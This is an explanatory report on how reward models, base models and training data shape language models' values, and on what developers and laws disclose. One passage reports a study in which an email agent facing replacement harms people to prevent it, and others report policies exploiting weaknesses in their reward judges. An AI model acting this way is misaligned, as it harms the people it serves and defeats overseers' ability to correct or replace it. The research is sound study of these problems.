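Ghazaryan and Dönmez had scores from the original RewardBench for 24 of the models in their pool. Thirteen were trained as reward models, and the other 11 were chatbots trained with preference optimisation methods such as DPO, which the researchers scored by their implicit rewards. The table shows rank correlations between the RewardBench score and the results of the social tests. For stereotypes, a positive number means models with higher benchmark scores tended to avoid stereotypes more.

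| Social test | All 24 models | 13 trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Size of the preference for "he" or "she" | −0.09 | −0.27 |

The correlations are statistically significant for race and religion in both columns, but not for gender stereotypes or pronouns in either. The correlation for accuracy is significant only across all 24 models. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench score would therefore tend to get one that avoids racial and religious stereotypes, but couldn't expect it to avoid gender stereotypes.

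Even for race and religion, a reward model's base-model family may matter more than its accuracy. Models with higher RewardBench scores avoided both kinds of stereotype better overall, but this is because some families do better on both measures. Among models from the same family, the score had almost no relation to how well they avoided either kind. The seven reward models that significantly disfavoured racial stereotypes also had the seven highest benchmark scores, but all of them were built on Llama 3, InternLM2 or Gemma 2. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that family is the better predictor. With so few models per family, the data can't show whether this is due to pretraining or to the preference data that developers used with each family.

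Some reward models in the pool also have similar accuracy but quite different social preferences. ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B scored 90.5 and 90.6 on RewardBench, but ArmoRM scored the non-stereotypical continuation higher in 54% of the pairs about race, compared with 69% for InternLM2-20B. BTRM-Qwen2-7B and Eurus-RM-7B were only 1.5 points apart on the benchmark, but on the pronoun test BTRM-Qwen2-7B scored "she" above "he" 22% of the time, compared with 65% for Eurus-RM-7B.

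## Experiments that separate the reward from the base model, the data and the algorithm

Reward models with nearly the same benchmark score, such as ArmoRM and InternLM2-20B, can rank stereotypes quite differently. This difference may not carry over to chatbots trained on them, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on the base model, the example answers it learns from before reinforcement learning, and the training algorithm, as well as the reward. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed.

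The result still depends on the alternatives compared. The table shows how often the trained policy refuses the lock-picking request for each combination of reward model and base policy, at β = 1.

| | Trained on A | Trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy refuses 20% of the time | 53% | 4% |
| Base policy refuses 0.1% of the time | 0.5% | 0.02% |

Replacing reward model A with reward model B lowers refusals by 49 points for the first base model and by half a point for the second. Replacing the first base model with the second lowers refusals by 52 points under A and by 4 under B. The share of a model's values that the reward explains therefore depends on the rewards, base models and settings being compared.

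### A reward built from Claude's constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) isolated the reward by building one whose parts they could adjust separately. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write a 329-item rubric from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave. Each item describes one behaviour and includes a scoring scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the grader. For example, one item covers how the model responds to a clever argument for breaking one of its absolute limits. The model scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it wavers slightly and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

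Changing an item's weight has a clear meaning only if the item measures one behaviour in one direction. The researchers therefore replaced an item on political balance with two items, one measuring how fully an answer develops the liberal case and the other how fully it develops the conservative case. Having two items also distinguishes answers that argue both sides from answers that argue neither.

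Sycophancy needed a different kind of grading, because a model that agrees with a user might have given the same answer without any sign of the user's opinion. The grader gets a new answer to the same request with all such signs removed, then scores how much the original answer differs from it on a scale from 0 to 4. A shift towards what the user wants counts as sycophancy, while a shift away from it counts as "performative independence", which is a separate item.

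Most of the 329 items rarely came up in the experiments, so the team used only 89. The reward r(x, y) is the weighted sum of an answer's scores on these 89 items. The rubric is the whole reward here, whereas OpenAI's rules supplemented a helpfulness reward model.

To set the starting weights, the researchers gave a language model the full constitution and several answers to a prompt. The model picked the best answer, then the best of those left, until it had ranked them all. The fitted weights are the ones that make these choices most likely under the formula

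P(y is picked) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over the answers still left)

When two answers are left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The team repeated the process with three language models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Each graded the answers, ranked them, and then served as the base model for training on the resulting reward.

### One constitution and three weights for sycophancy

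The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive with Gemma as the judge, near zero with Qwen and negative with GPT-OSS, although all three were given the same constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. When two answers scored equally on the other 88 items, Gemma tended to prefer the more sycophantic one.

So the choice of judge can turn a penalty into a bonus. But the three models differed in more than their judgement, because each ranked its own pool of answers and did its own grading. The team also fitted 89 weights to about 800 rankings per model, and the items overlap, so any single weight may be imprecise.

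Because the weights are readable, a developer can see Gemma's bonus for sycophancy and remove it. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to find out what an ordinary reward model has learned by searching for a written rubric that reproduces its choices.

Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours couldn't get a negative weight and undesirable ones couldn't get a positive weight. They didn't constrain the weights of the two political items. The later experiments gave similar results with this version.

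### Changing only the weights

To train each policy, the researchers used the reward to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed pool, then fine-tuned the base model on the selected answers. They kept the prompts, pools, item scores and training settings the same each time, so two policies built from the same base model could differ only because different reward weights had led to different answers being selected.

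Repeated samples from one model tend to be similar, so the team instructed the models to write varied answers. Each political question had nine answers, which argued the liberal and conservative cases to different degrees. Each harmful request had four answers: two from an existing dataset, a softened rewrite and a refusal.

For political lean, the adjusted reward was

new reward = r + (s / 2) · SD · (conservative argument score − liberal argument score)

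where SD is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers and s is the steering strength. With s = 1, an answer gains half a standard deviation for each point by which its conservative argument outscores its liberal one. The researchers tried values of s from −3 to 3, and also infinite values, which pick answers by this criterion first and use the rest of the reward only to choose among the best.

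| Behaviour | Change to the reward | How the team measured it | Held-out test | Effect on the trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political lean | More weight on conservative argument, less on liberal | −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative) | Seven topics, including abortion, guns and race | More conservative |
| Helpfulness and harm | More weight on four helpfulness items | Helpfulness 0 to 3, harmfulness 1 to 5 | Requests involving insults, discrimination or psychological harm | More helpful and more harmful |
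| Sycophancy | Penalty on sycophancy and performative independence | Gap between ratings of the same text when the user likes or dislikes it | Written arguments, after training on poems and maths solutions | Smaller gap |

All three base models moved in the directions shown, both on new prompts of the kind used in training and on the held-out prompts. Each test set had 200 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judged political lean, helpfulness and harmfulness.

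The political effect was large. Gaebler and colleagues put the same questions to existing open and closed models and found that their own policies covered a comparable range. The policies built on Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. Changing two of the 89 weights was enough to make one base model more liberal or more conservative than the existing models in the comparison.

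The four helpfulness items have names such as "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals". None of them is about harm, and the weights on the harm items didn't change, yet harmfulness rose along with helpfulness. This is partly because the researchers kept only prompts for which people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe.

The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but putting more weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative policies more liberal, particularly those built on Gemma. On 200 questions from MMLU and 200 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, scores stayed broadly stable whatever the weights, though some policies did worse than their base models.

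The penalty on sycophancy worked even for GPT-OSS, whose fitted weight was already negative. With stronger penalties, the gap between ratings of the same text fell below that of every comparison model. It didn't disappear, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy score.

### Biased labels and gender stereotypes

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether a bias in the preference data reaches the trained policy. The policy reads a description of a person and recommends one of two occupations, one in which women hold at least 90% of the jobs and one in which they hold at most 10%. Each description appears once with a woman's name and once with a man's, so a policy that ignores the name gives the stereotyped answer 50% of the time.

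In the original preference data, 52–58% of the preferred recommendations matched the stereotype. The researchers then took each preference that went against the stereotype and reversed it with probability q, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. At q = 1, every preference matched the stereotype.

They fine-tuned five public reward models on these data: OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, three Llama-based Skywork models and QRM-Gemma-2-27B. They also refitted the rubric's weights. They then used each reward to pick answers from the same pools and trained the policies on those answers.

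As q rose, the policies trained on the five neural reward models' picks gave stereotyped recommendations much more often, while those trained on the rubric's picks hardly changed. The bias from the neural reward models also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

The rubric has an item for whether people are treated differently because of their gender, but no item for which gender benefits. Its weights can therefore penalise unequal treatment but can't directly reward sending women to jobs that mostly women do, whereas a neural reward model can.

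The comparison wasn't entirely equal, though. The neural reward models were fine-tuned only on 400 biased pairs, while the rubric's weights were fit to 200 biased pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects. Each of those rankings had four to nine answers, so the biased pairs supplied only about 6% of the choices used to fit the weights. This dilution may explain some of the rubric's resistance to the bias.

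### Why reinforcement learning might give different results

Gaebler and colleagues' procedure is a form of rejection sampling with answers written to specification, and it probably exaggerates how much changing the reward would shift a policy in reinforcement learning. Suppose a base policy writes a strongly conservative answer 1% of the time, and the reward scores that answer three points above all others. In the ideal case with β = 1, reinforcement learning would raise the answer's share to about 17%. In the experiment, the answer would be in the pool from the start and, as the highest scorer, would become the training example for that prompt.

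Reinforcement learning would also give the policy more chances to exploit the grader's mistakes than a fixed pool of answers does. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their reward would work in that setting. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did use rubrics to train policies on their own answers, but in medicine and science, not on political or social values.

The team also trained only one policy for each setting. The confidence intervals therefore cover variation between test questions, but not between training runs.

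A developer choosing between two public reward models is unlikely to face a contrast as sharp as the one between weights of s = −3 and s = 3. The experiment is good evidence that a reward can determine a model's political lean, but not that existing reward models differ enough to do so. The gender test is closer to a real choice, since five public reward models picked answers from the same pools. But the researchers had first trained all five on the same biased pairs, and they measured only stereotyped recommendations.

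### Base models and honesty about a bad cake

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback, labelled by AI, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, labelled by people) and two algorithms (PPO and DPO).

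To measure values, they borrowed a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, an expert privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the expert would say from eight options. The psychological model assumes that the probability of choosing remark u is proportional to

exp(α · [w_inf · U_inf(u) + w_soc · U_soc(u) + w_pre · U_pre(u)])

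U_inf measures how well the remark conveys the true rating, and U_soc measures how good a rating the baker will infer from it. U_pre measures how well the remark projects the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. That balance is a fourth quantity, φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). People who want to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake something like "not amazing". The researchers inferred the weights that best explain a language model's choices.

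The Qwen policies put more weight than the Llama policies on conveying the true rating, and less on how they came across, whatever the dataset or algorithm. The dataset had a smaller effect. Both base models gave more weight to honesty after training on UltraFeedback and more to the baker's feelings after training on HH-RLHF. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the gap between the two base models never closed. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm.

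ArmoRM supplied the reward in every PPO run, whichever dataset was used, so this doesn't show that the base model matters more than the reward model. The two datasets affected the PPO policies through a round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and presumably through the prompts. ArmoRM's own training data included parts of both datasets. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this overlap and the short training may explain why PPO and DPO gave such similar results.

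One exception hints that a shared reward can make different models more alike. PPO with ArmoRM brought φ to about 0.7 for all four combinations of base model and dataset. Under DPO, which doesn't use ArmoRM, the Qwen policies moved close to 1 while the Llama policies kept a more even balance. But the four PPO runs shared the algorithm as well as ArmoRM, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

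Meta and Alibaba had post-trained the base models before the experiment began, so part of the apparent effect of the base model may come from the rewards those companies used.

### What fine-tuning and each algorithm contribute

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by starting from pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They tracked how the models' opinions changed through two stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then training on preferences. At regular intervals they collected five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer took a supporting, opposing or neutral stance on the topic. They defined drift as the change in a stance's average probability over a training stage.

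Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised its neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, and they came close to their peak within the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised its neutral answers by only 1 point and its supportive ones by 15. The datasets lean the same way, since 72% of the examples related to the test questions were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

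The team then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with its starting point. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the same data. The table shows the change in the share of supporting and opposing answers, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: oppose | DPO: support | DPO: oppose | SimPO: support | SimPO: oppose |
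|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +1 | +7 | +6 | +11 | 0 |
| Immigration | +11 | 0 | +2 | +10 | +18 | −1 |
| Climate change | +20 | −1 | +1 | +10 | +27 | −3 |

A rise of 20 or 27 points in support on climate change is hard to dismiss, although Bhatia and colleagues describe these drifts as minimal. The rise is more than half the size of the WildChat effect on immigration. All three algorithms made neutral answers less common, but on immigration and climate change PPO and SimPO replaced them with support, while DPO replaced them mostly with opposition.

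For most topics, the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. A reward model can learn little about immigration from such pairs, so its preferences on the topic may come mostly from its own base model, as they did for words about love and freedom. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the drift under PPO.

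To give the algorithms something to learn, the researchers made a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. One version always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. On immigration, training the smaller Llama model to prefer support raised its supportive answers by 53 points under DPO, 15 under SimPO and zero under PPO. Training it with PPO to prefer opposition lowered them by only 2 points.

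This seems to contradict the results of Gaebler and colleagues, in which a preference for one side moved policies a long way. Their procedure has no KL penalty, which probably accounts for much of the difference. If a reward model scores supporting answers two points above opposing ones, and the policy starts out evenly split, the ideal policy supports the position 88% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 1 but only 55% of the time with β = 10. Bhatia and colleagues found larger drifts under PPO when they weakened the penalty.

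### Fine-tuning data can carry an earlier reward

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar result for commercial models. The researchers gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, using Gemini's usual examples, and compared them with the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two versions scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had expected a difference, and they caution that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

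In OpenAI's experiments with rule-based rewards, by contrast, changing only the reward greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. The two findings are compatible, because reinforcement learning would have little left to change if Gemini's reward and fine-tuning examples favoured the same behaviour. The Gemini comparison shows what reinforcement learning added in this case, but it can't show what another reward model would have done, because Google DeepMind didn't train Gemini with a different reward.

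Fine-tuning on another chatbot's answers can also pass on the preferences of a reward model the developer has never seen. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, wrote many of the answers in WildChat, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality of the models they fine-tuned on WildChat to GPT-3.5's tendency to avoid taking a position. In Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, the reward affected the model only through the fine-tuning examples it was used to select. So even when a behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning, a reward may still be its original source.

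Values can also change without any reward model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents based the preferences on affordability, and the other's based them on pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

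The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both sets of values, so the earlier documents determined which set each copy adopted. Underspecification can therefore occur in the policy as well as in the reward model.

Li and colleagues used the same method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on explanatory documents before fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. Fine-tuning without the documents, on examples that included written reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

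### How far a trained value spreads

A policy that changes on the test questions may not have changed elsewhere. Anthropic found that one kind of training lowered a model's measured rate of harmful actions as an agent but didn't improve its results on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems improved its alignment, though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

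In the rubric experiment, a policy trained on questions about taxation and immigration also gave more conservative answers to held-out questions about guns and abortion. Every prompt was a direct request for an opinion, so the results don't show whether the policy would also slant a news summary or give different advice to someone thinking of joining a union. The cake questions have the same limitation because they are multiple choice.

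The reward's influence is also harder to measure when it affects only some of a model's behavior. If a new reward changes only a model's answers to opinion questions, a study that uses only those questions will overstate the reward's effect. If the change appears only in long conversations or when the model works as an agent, the same study will miss it.

### A direct test of the choice of reward model

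None of these experiments trains one policy by reinforcement learning on several public reward models of similar accuracy and then measures its values. Malik and colleagues and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* already did this training, but measured only the quality of the answers. If the trained policies were kept, testing them for refusals, sycophancy and political lean would take little extra work.

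A new experiment could train at least two base policies on each reward model, at two or more strengths of the KL penalty, with the same prompts and fine-tuning examples throughout. Each combination would need several runs with different random seeds. If policies trained on different reward models differed no more than repeated runs with the same one, the choice between those reward models would have had no detectable effect on values. If they differed more, comparing the differences across base policies and penalties would show when the choice matters most.

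## What developers disclose about their reward models and what the rules require

To test how a reward model affects a chatbot's values, outside researchers need to know which reward model the developer used and, ideally, have a copy. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, often name the model that judged answers during training and explain why they chose it, mostly citing how capable it is and how hard it is to exploit rather than which values it favours. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of the values they want their models to have but much less about the rewards they use. European law requires developers to tell regulators, but not the public, what a model is designed to optimise for.

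### Who judges open-ended answers

Developers mostly use automatic checks as the reward for mathematics and code. Open-ended answers, such as advice or essays, need a judge. For this role, many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about the answers before scoring them.

The table below draws on six technical reports: *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from the chipmaker Nvidia, *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) from the online retailer Shopee, and *Olmo 3* (2025) from Ai2.

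| Trained model | Judge of open-ended answers | Judge's base model | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | The model itself, using rubrics | Kimi K2 | Extends training to subjective tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model itself, using rubrics | DeepSeek-V4 | Robust scores from few human labels |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | Generalises better, harder to exploit |
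| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Generative reward model | Nvidia's own Ultra | Smaller judges are easier to exploit |
| Shopee's CompassMax-V3 | Generative reward model | Qwen3-8B, trained further by DeepSeek | Reasons well and decides reliably |
| OLMo 3 | A GPT model for about half of the DPO preference pairs, and a language-model judge for chat in reinforcement learning | GPT (for the pairs) | High contrast between the answers in a pair improves results |

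None of these reasons is about what the judge prefers in cases where good judges could disagree. Nvidia tracked the accuracy of the Nano model's judge on two public benchmarks and an internal test set, and Shopee used its own test set.

When a model judges its own answers, there may be no fixed reward model to examine later. DeepSeek trains the same network to write answers and to judge them, so the standards it applies can change during training. Moonshot also keeps updating Kimi K2's judge during training, using tasks with checkable answers, but Shopee froze its judge before training the policy.

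A detailed report can also omit the reward model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains how DeepSeek builds tasks for coding agents and runs millions of test environments, but names no reward model for open-ended answers. In the last stage of training, the model learns to imitate more than 40 specialised teacher models, each of which could pass on the preferences of whatever reward trained it. The reported tests of the finished model cover reasoning and agent tasks, so they wouldn't reveal a change in sycophancy or political lean.

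### Kimi K2's published rubric

Moonshot disclosed more than most developers, because it printed many of the criteria that Kimi K2 used to judge its own answers. The judge compares pairs of answers using three kinds of rubric. The core rubrics, which Moonshot says represent the assistant's "fundamental values", ask for:

- a short, relevant answer that makes a single clear choice when the user expects one
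- natural and engaged conversation, with a suitable tone
- an objective manner, without flattery or remarks about the question itself

Two further rules are meant to stop the model from exploiting the judge. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. Moonshot's staff also wrote rubrics for particular instructions, which the appendix doesn't reproduce.

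In the same appendix, Moonshot warns that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. As a result, the model "may occasionally overstate certainty". Moonshot attributes this to the core rubrics, which reward decisive answers, and to the rules, which penalise disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also penalised hedging, but outsiders had to run an experiment to find this out. If the rubric is written down, a reader can spot such a penalty in advance, and a developer can fix it by changing a sentence.

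But the published text doesn't fully describe the reward. The appendix mentions the penalty for hedging only in its discussion of limitations, and neither of the two printed rules contains it. Moonshot also says that the judge can weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", meaning the preferences it already has. Those preferences can strongly affect its judgements. When Gaebler and colleagues gave three language models the same constitution, one favoured sycophancy and another penalised it.

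The rubrics forbid compliments but not agreeing with a user who is wrong. A model could follow both published rules and still abandon a correct answer whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" The appendix includes no measurement of how often Kimi K2 overstates its certainty, and no comparison with a version trained without the penalty for hedging.

Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), was less specific. It says that generative reward models score general tasks according to "Kimi's internal value criteria" and names some of them, including helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and the visual quality of documents the model produces. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the model couldn't overfit to one, and extended this kind of judging from chat to coding and search agents. The description of the method doesn't include the rubrics' text. Kimi (2026) announced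 the larger Kimi K3 model but left the details of training to a later technical report.

### Nvidia's change of judge

Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, with a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (March 2026) describes using the same kind of reward model. It lists the data for this stage of training as Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data, synthetic safety examples, and part of a public collection of votes on chatbot answers.

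By June 2026, Nvidia had built a new reward model on its own Ultra model. It had noticed that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. That is a good reason to use a stronger one, but Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on different base models can have different preferences even after training on identical data. In its account of the new reward model, Nvidia doesn't say whether the model's preferences differ from those of the Qwen-based one.

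NVIDIA has released the new judge, the finished model and the training datasets, so others could investigate this. They could give the judge the tests of hedging, agreement and political statements that researchers have used on older reward models. But the judge has 550 billion parameters, so it would be much more expensive to run than the small reward models in most of those studies.

A copy of Nvidia's judge isn't enough to reconstruct the reward, because the judge can score answers according to written principles, and Nvidia's account of the training doesn't list the principles used in each round. Two developers with the same judge could give it different principles and train quite different chatbots. Nvidia says the principles let it target new weaknesses without retraining the judge. After each round, the team tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks and collected data to address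 the weaknesses it found.

A reward model can also influence a language model's values before reinforcement learning begins. To make fine-tuning examples for Ultra, Nvidia sampled several answers to each prompt from GLM-5, another company's language model, and kept the one that an Nvidia reward model scored highest. A disclosure that covers only the reinforcement learning stage would omit this influence.

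In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported two more changes. When there were several criteria, the Ultra judge had scored each one and then given an overall verdict, which served as the reward. For the newer model, Nvidia used the average of the separate scores instead. If one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and another scores 2 and 5, the average treats them as equal, while an overall verdict could favour either. The report mentions this change in one sentence and gives no reason.

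The second change was to compare each of the policy's answers with an answer from Google's Gemma 4 instead of with the policy's other answers. The judge receives both answers together, so the Gemma answer might influence which qualities affect its judgment. If the judge scored each answer separately, subtracting the same Gemma answer's score every time would not change the ranking. Nvidia evaluated the resulting improvements on an internal chat benchmark.

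Nvidia did report testing whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, a trait close to hedging. It rewarded Nemotron 3 Ultra for declining to answer when uncertain, and adjusted this reward during training to balance accuracy against made-up answers. On a test of avoiding made-up answers, the model's score rose from 4.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 46.3 after the first stage of reinforcement learning. It reached 78.7 after the model had also learned from specialised teacher models, including one trained to abstain. Many things changed between these stages, so the reward for abstaining may not explain the whole increase. Still, the scores from each stage show roughly when the behaviour changed, and a developer could publish similar scores for sycophancy or refusals.

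### Length penalties

Developers disclose much more about answer length than about most other traits. Long answers cost more to generate, so developers have a practical reason to measure length.

Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) that answers grew considerably longer during reinforcement learning, so it increased the length penalties in the part of training that used the generative reward model. Repeatedly tightening and loosening the penalties helped accuracy while keeping answers shorter. Moonshot tested a similar method, which alternately applies and removes a length limit, and cut output by 25–30% with little effect on performance.

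*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the exact form of its penalty on reasoning. Users can choose how much effort the model should spend, and the penalty for each token falls as the chosen effort b rises:

penalty per token ∝ exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

where b_min is the lowest effort used in training and τ sets how quickly the penalty falls. The public version of the model offers efforts of 50, 75 and 100. If b_min were 50 and τ were 25, the penalty at an effort of 75 would be 37% of the penalty at 50, and at 100 it would be 14%. DeepSeek also caps the total penalty for each answer.

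This shows how precisely a developer can describe part of a reward. These accounts cover the effects on length and performance, but a length penalty can also change other traits, as it did in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

### What outsiders found in OLMo 3's preference data

Because Ai2 fully disclosed how it trained OLMo 3, outsiders can see how its preference data affected the model. Ai2 found that DPO works well only when the two answers in a preference pair differ clearly in quality. It also found that the unfiltered data favoured longer answers, and corrected for this. The correction lowered benchmark scores at first but led to a better model after reinforcement learning.

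*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026) examined how a dataset of 260,000 preference pairs affects sycophancy. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen3 model. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the last 10,000 came from longer conversations.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO as before it, and the increase persisted through later reinforcement learning. A model trained only on the GPT-judged pairs was less sycophantic than one trained only on the pairs from the large and small Qwen models. The method of deciding which answer is better therefore affected sycophancy, although the two sets may also differ in other ways.

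The outside researchers could collect this training evidence because Ai2 had released the model at each stage, along with the data. Ai2's own summary of its findings on preference data discusses benchmark performance, length and usability, but not sycophancy.

### What reward-model developers report

Many developers and researchers use reward models trained by others, so the documents that come with those models matter too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced eight widely used reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The developers assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after two stages of checking. People checked some of the data, and language models guided by those people labelled the rest.

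The paper presents the series as good at "capturing general human preferences". One of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks the developers used. These covered correctness, safety and resistance to style biases, among other qualities.

But strong results on seven benchmarks don't show what biases a reward model has. Fein and colleagues later found that one model in this series, Skywork-Llama-8B, heavily penalises hedging. A developer would need findings like this to predict how the reward model might change a chatbot's manner.

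### Published values and unpublished rewards

OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their reward models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude cover honesty, flattery, political questions and when to refuse, but the companies have published much less about how they turn these documents into rewards.

OpenAI has confirmed that its reward signals include one for following the Model Spec and, for GPT-5, one based on sycophancy scores. The accounts of these signals don't include their relative weights, so readers can't tell how much following the Model Spec counts compared with pleasing users.

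When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers. This directly links the published values to the preferences used in training, but the same text can produce different rewards, as the three judges in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment showed. Readers can learn from the constitution what Anthropic wants from Claude, but they would need the rankings or the resulting reward to check whether the training favours it.

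### What the law asks for

The closest legal rule is in Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The annex doesn't name reward models, but they fit this description well.

A developer could still satisfy the requirement with very little detail. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a form for this documentation. In the form's example of a training description, developers trained a model on human preferences to align it with human values and make it more useful, with no mention of whose preferences or which values. The form also has an entry for how and why the developer made its key design choices, where a reason for choosing a particular reward model would belong.

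The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, and national authorities can request this information, but the Act doesn't require developers to publish it. Many free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation requirement, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A July 2025 US executive order requires the language models that the federal government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A political lean that a reward model picked up from its base model without anyone noticing might not count as intentional.

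In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for basic documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. Agencies can also ask about training after pretraining and about tests for political bias. The answers could reveal a reward model's preferences, but vendors can comply without identifying the reward model.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic harm, such as an AI system helping someone build a weapon that kills many people. Whether SB 53 covers a model depends partly on the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but not on what the reward favoured. Neither law requires a developer to disclose that a new reward model has made its chatbot more agreeable, cautious or partisan.

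## Arguments for and against documenting the choice as a decision about values

European law already requires developers to explain their key design choices to regulators, but a developer can comply without saying how its reward model might change a chatbot's values. A fuller record would list the reward models the developer considered, show how they differ on traits such as caution and agreeableness, and give the reason for the final choice. The developer could still choose any of them. This idea draws on several works but does not appear in exactly this form in any of them.

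### The case for a written record

Suppose two reward models are equally accurate, but one favours refusals more than the other. The team will then choose on some other basis, such as the licence, the running cost or which model it happened to test first. That choice could affect millions of users, who can't see that the team made one.

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes arbitrary choices from random ones. A choice is random if someone deliberately leaves it to chance, and arbitrary if someone makes it without thought, perhaps without knowing there was anything to decide. A developer who takes the reward model at the top of a leaderboard may have good reasons to care about accuracy, but is making an arbitrary choice about refusals or political lean.

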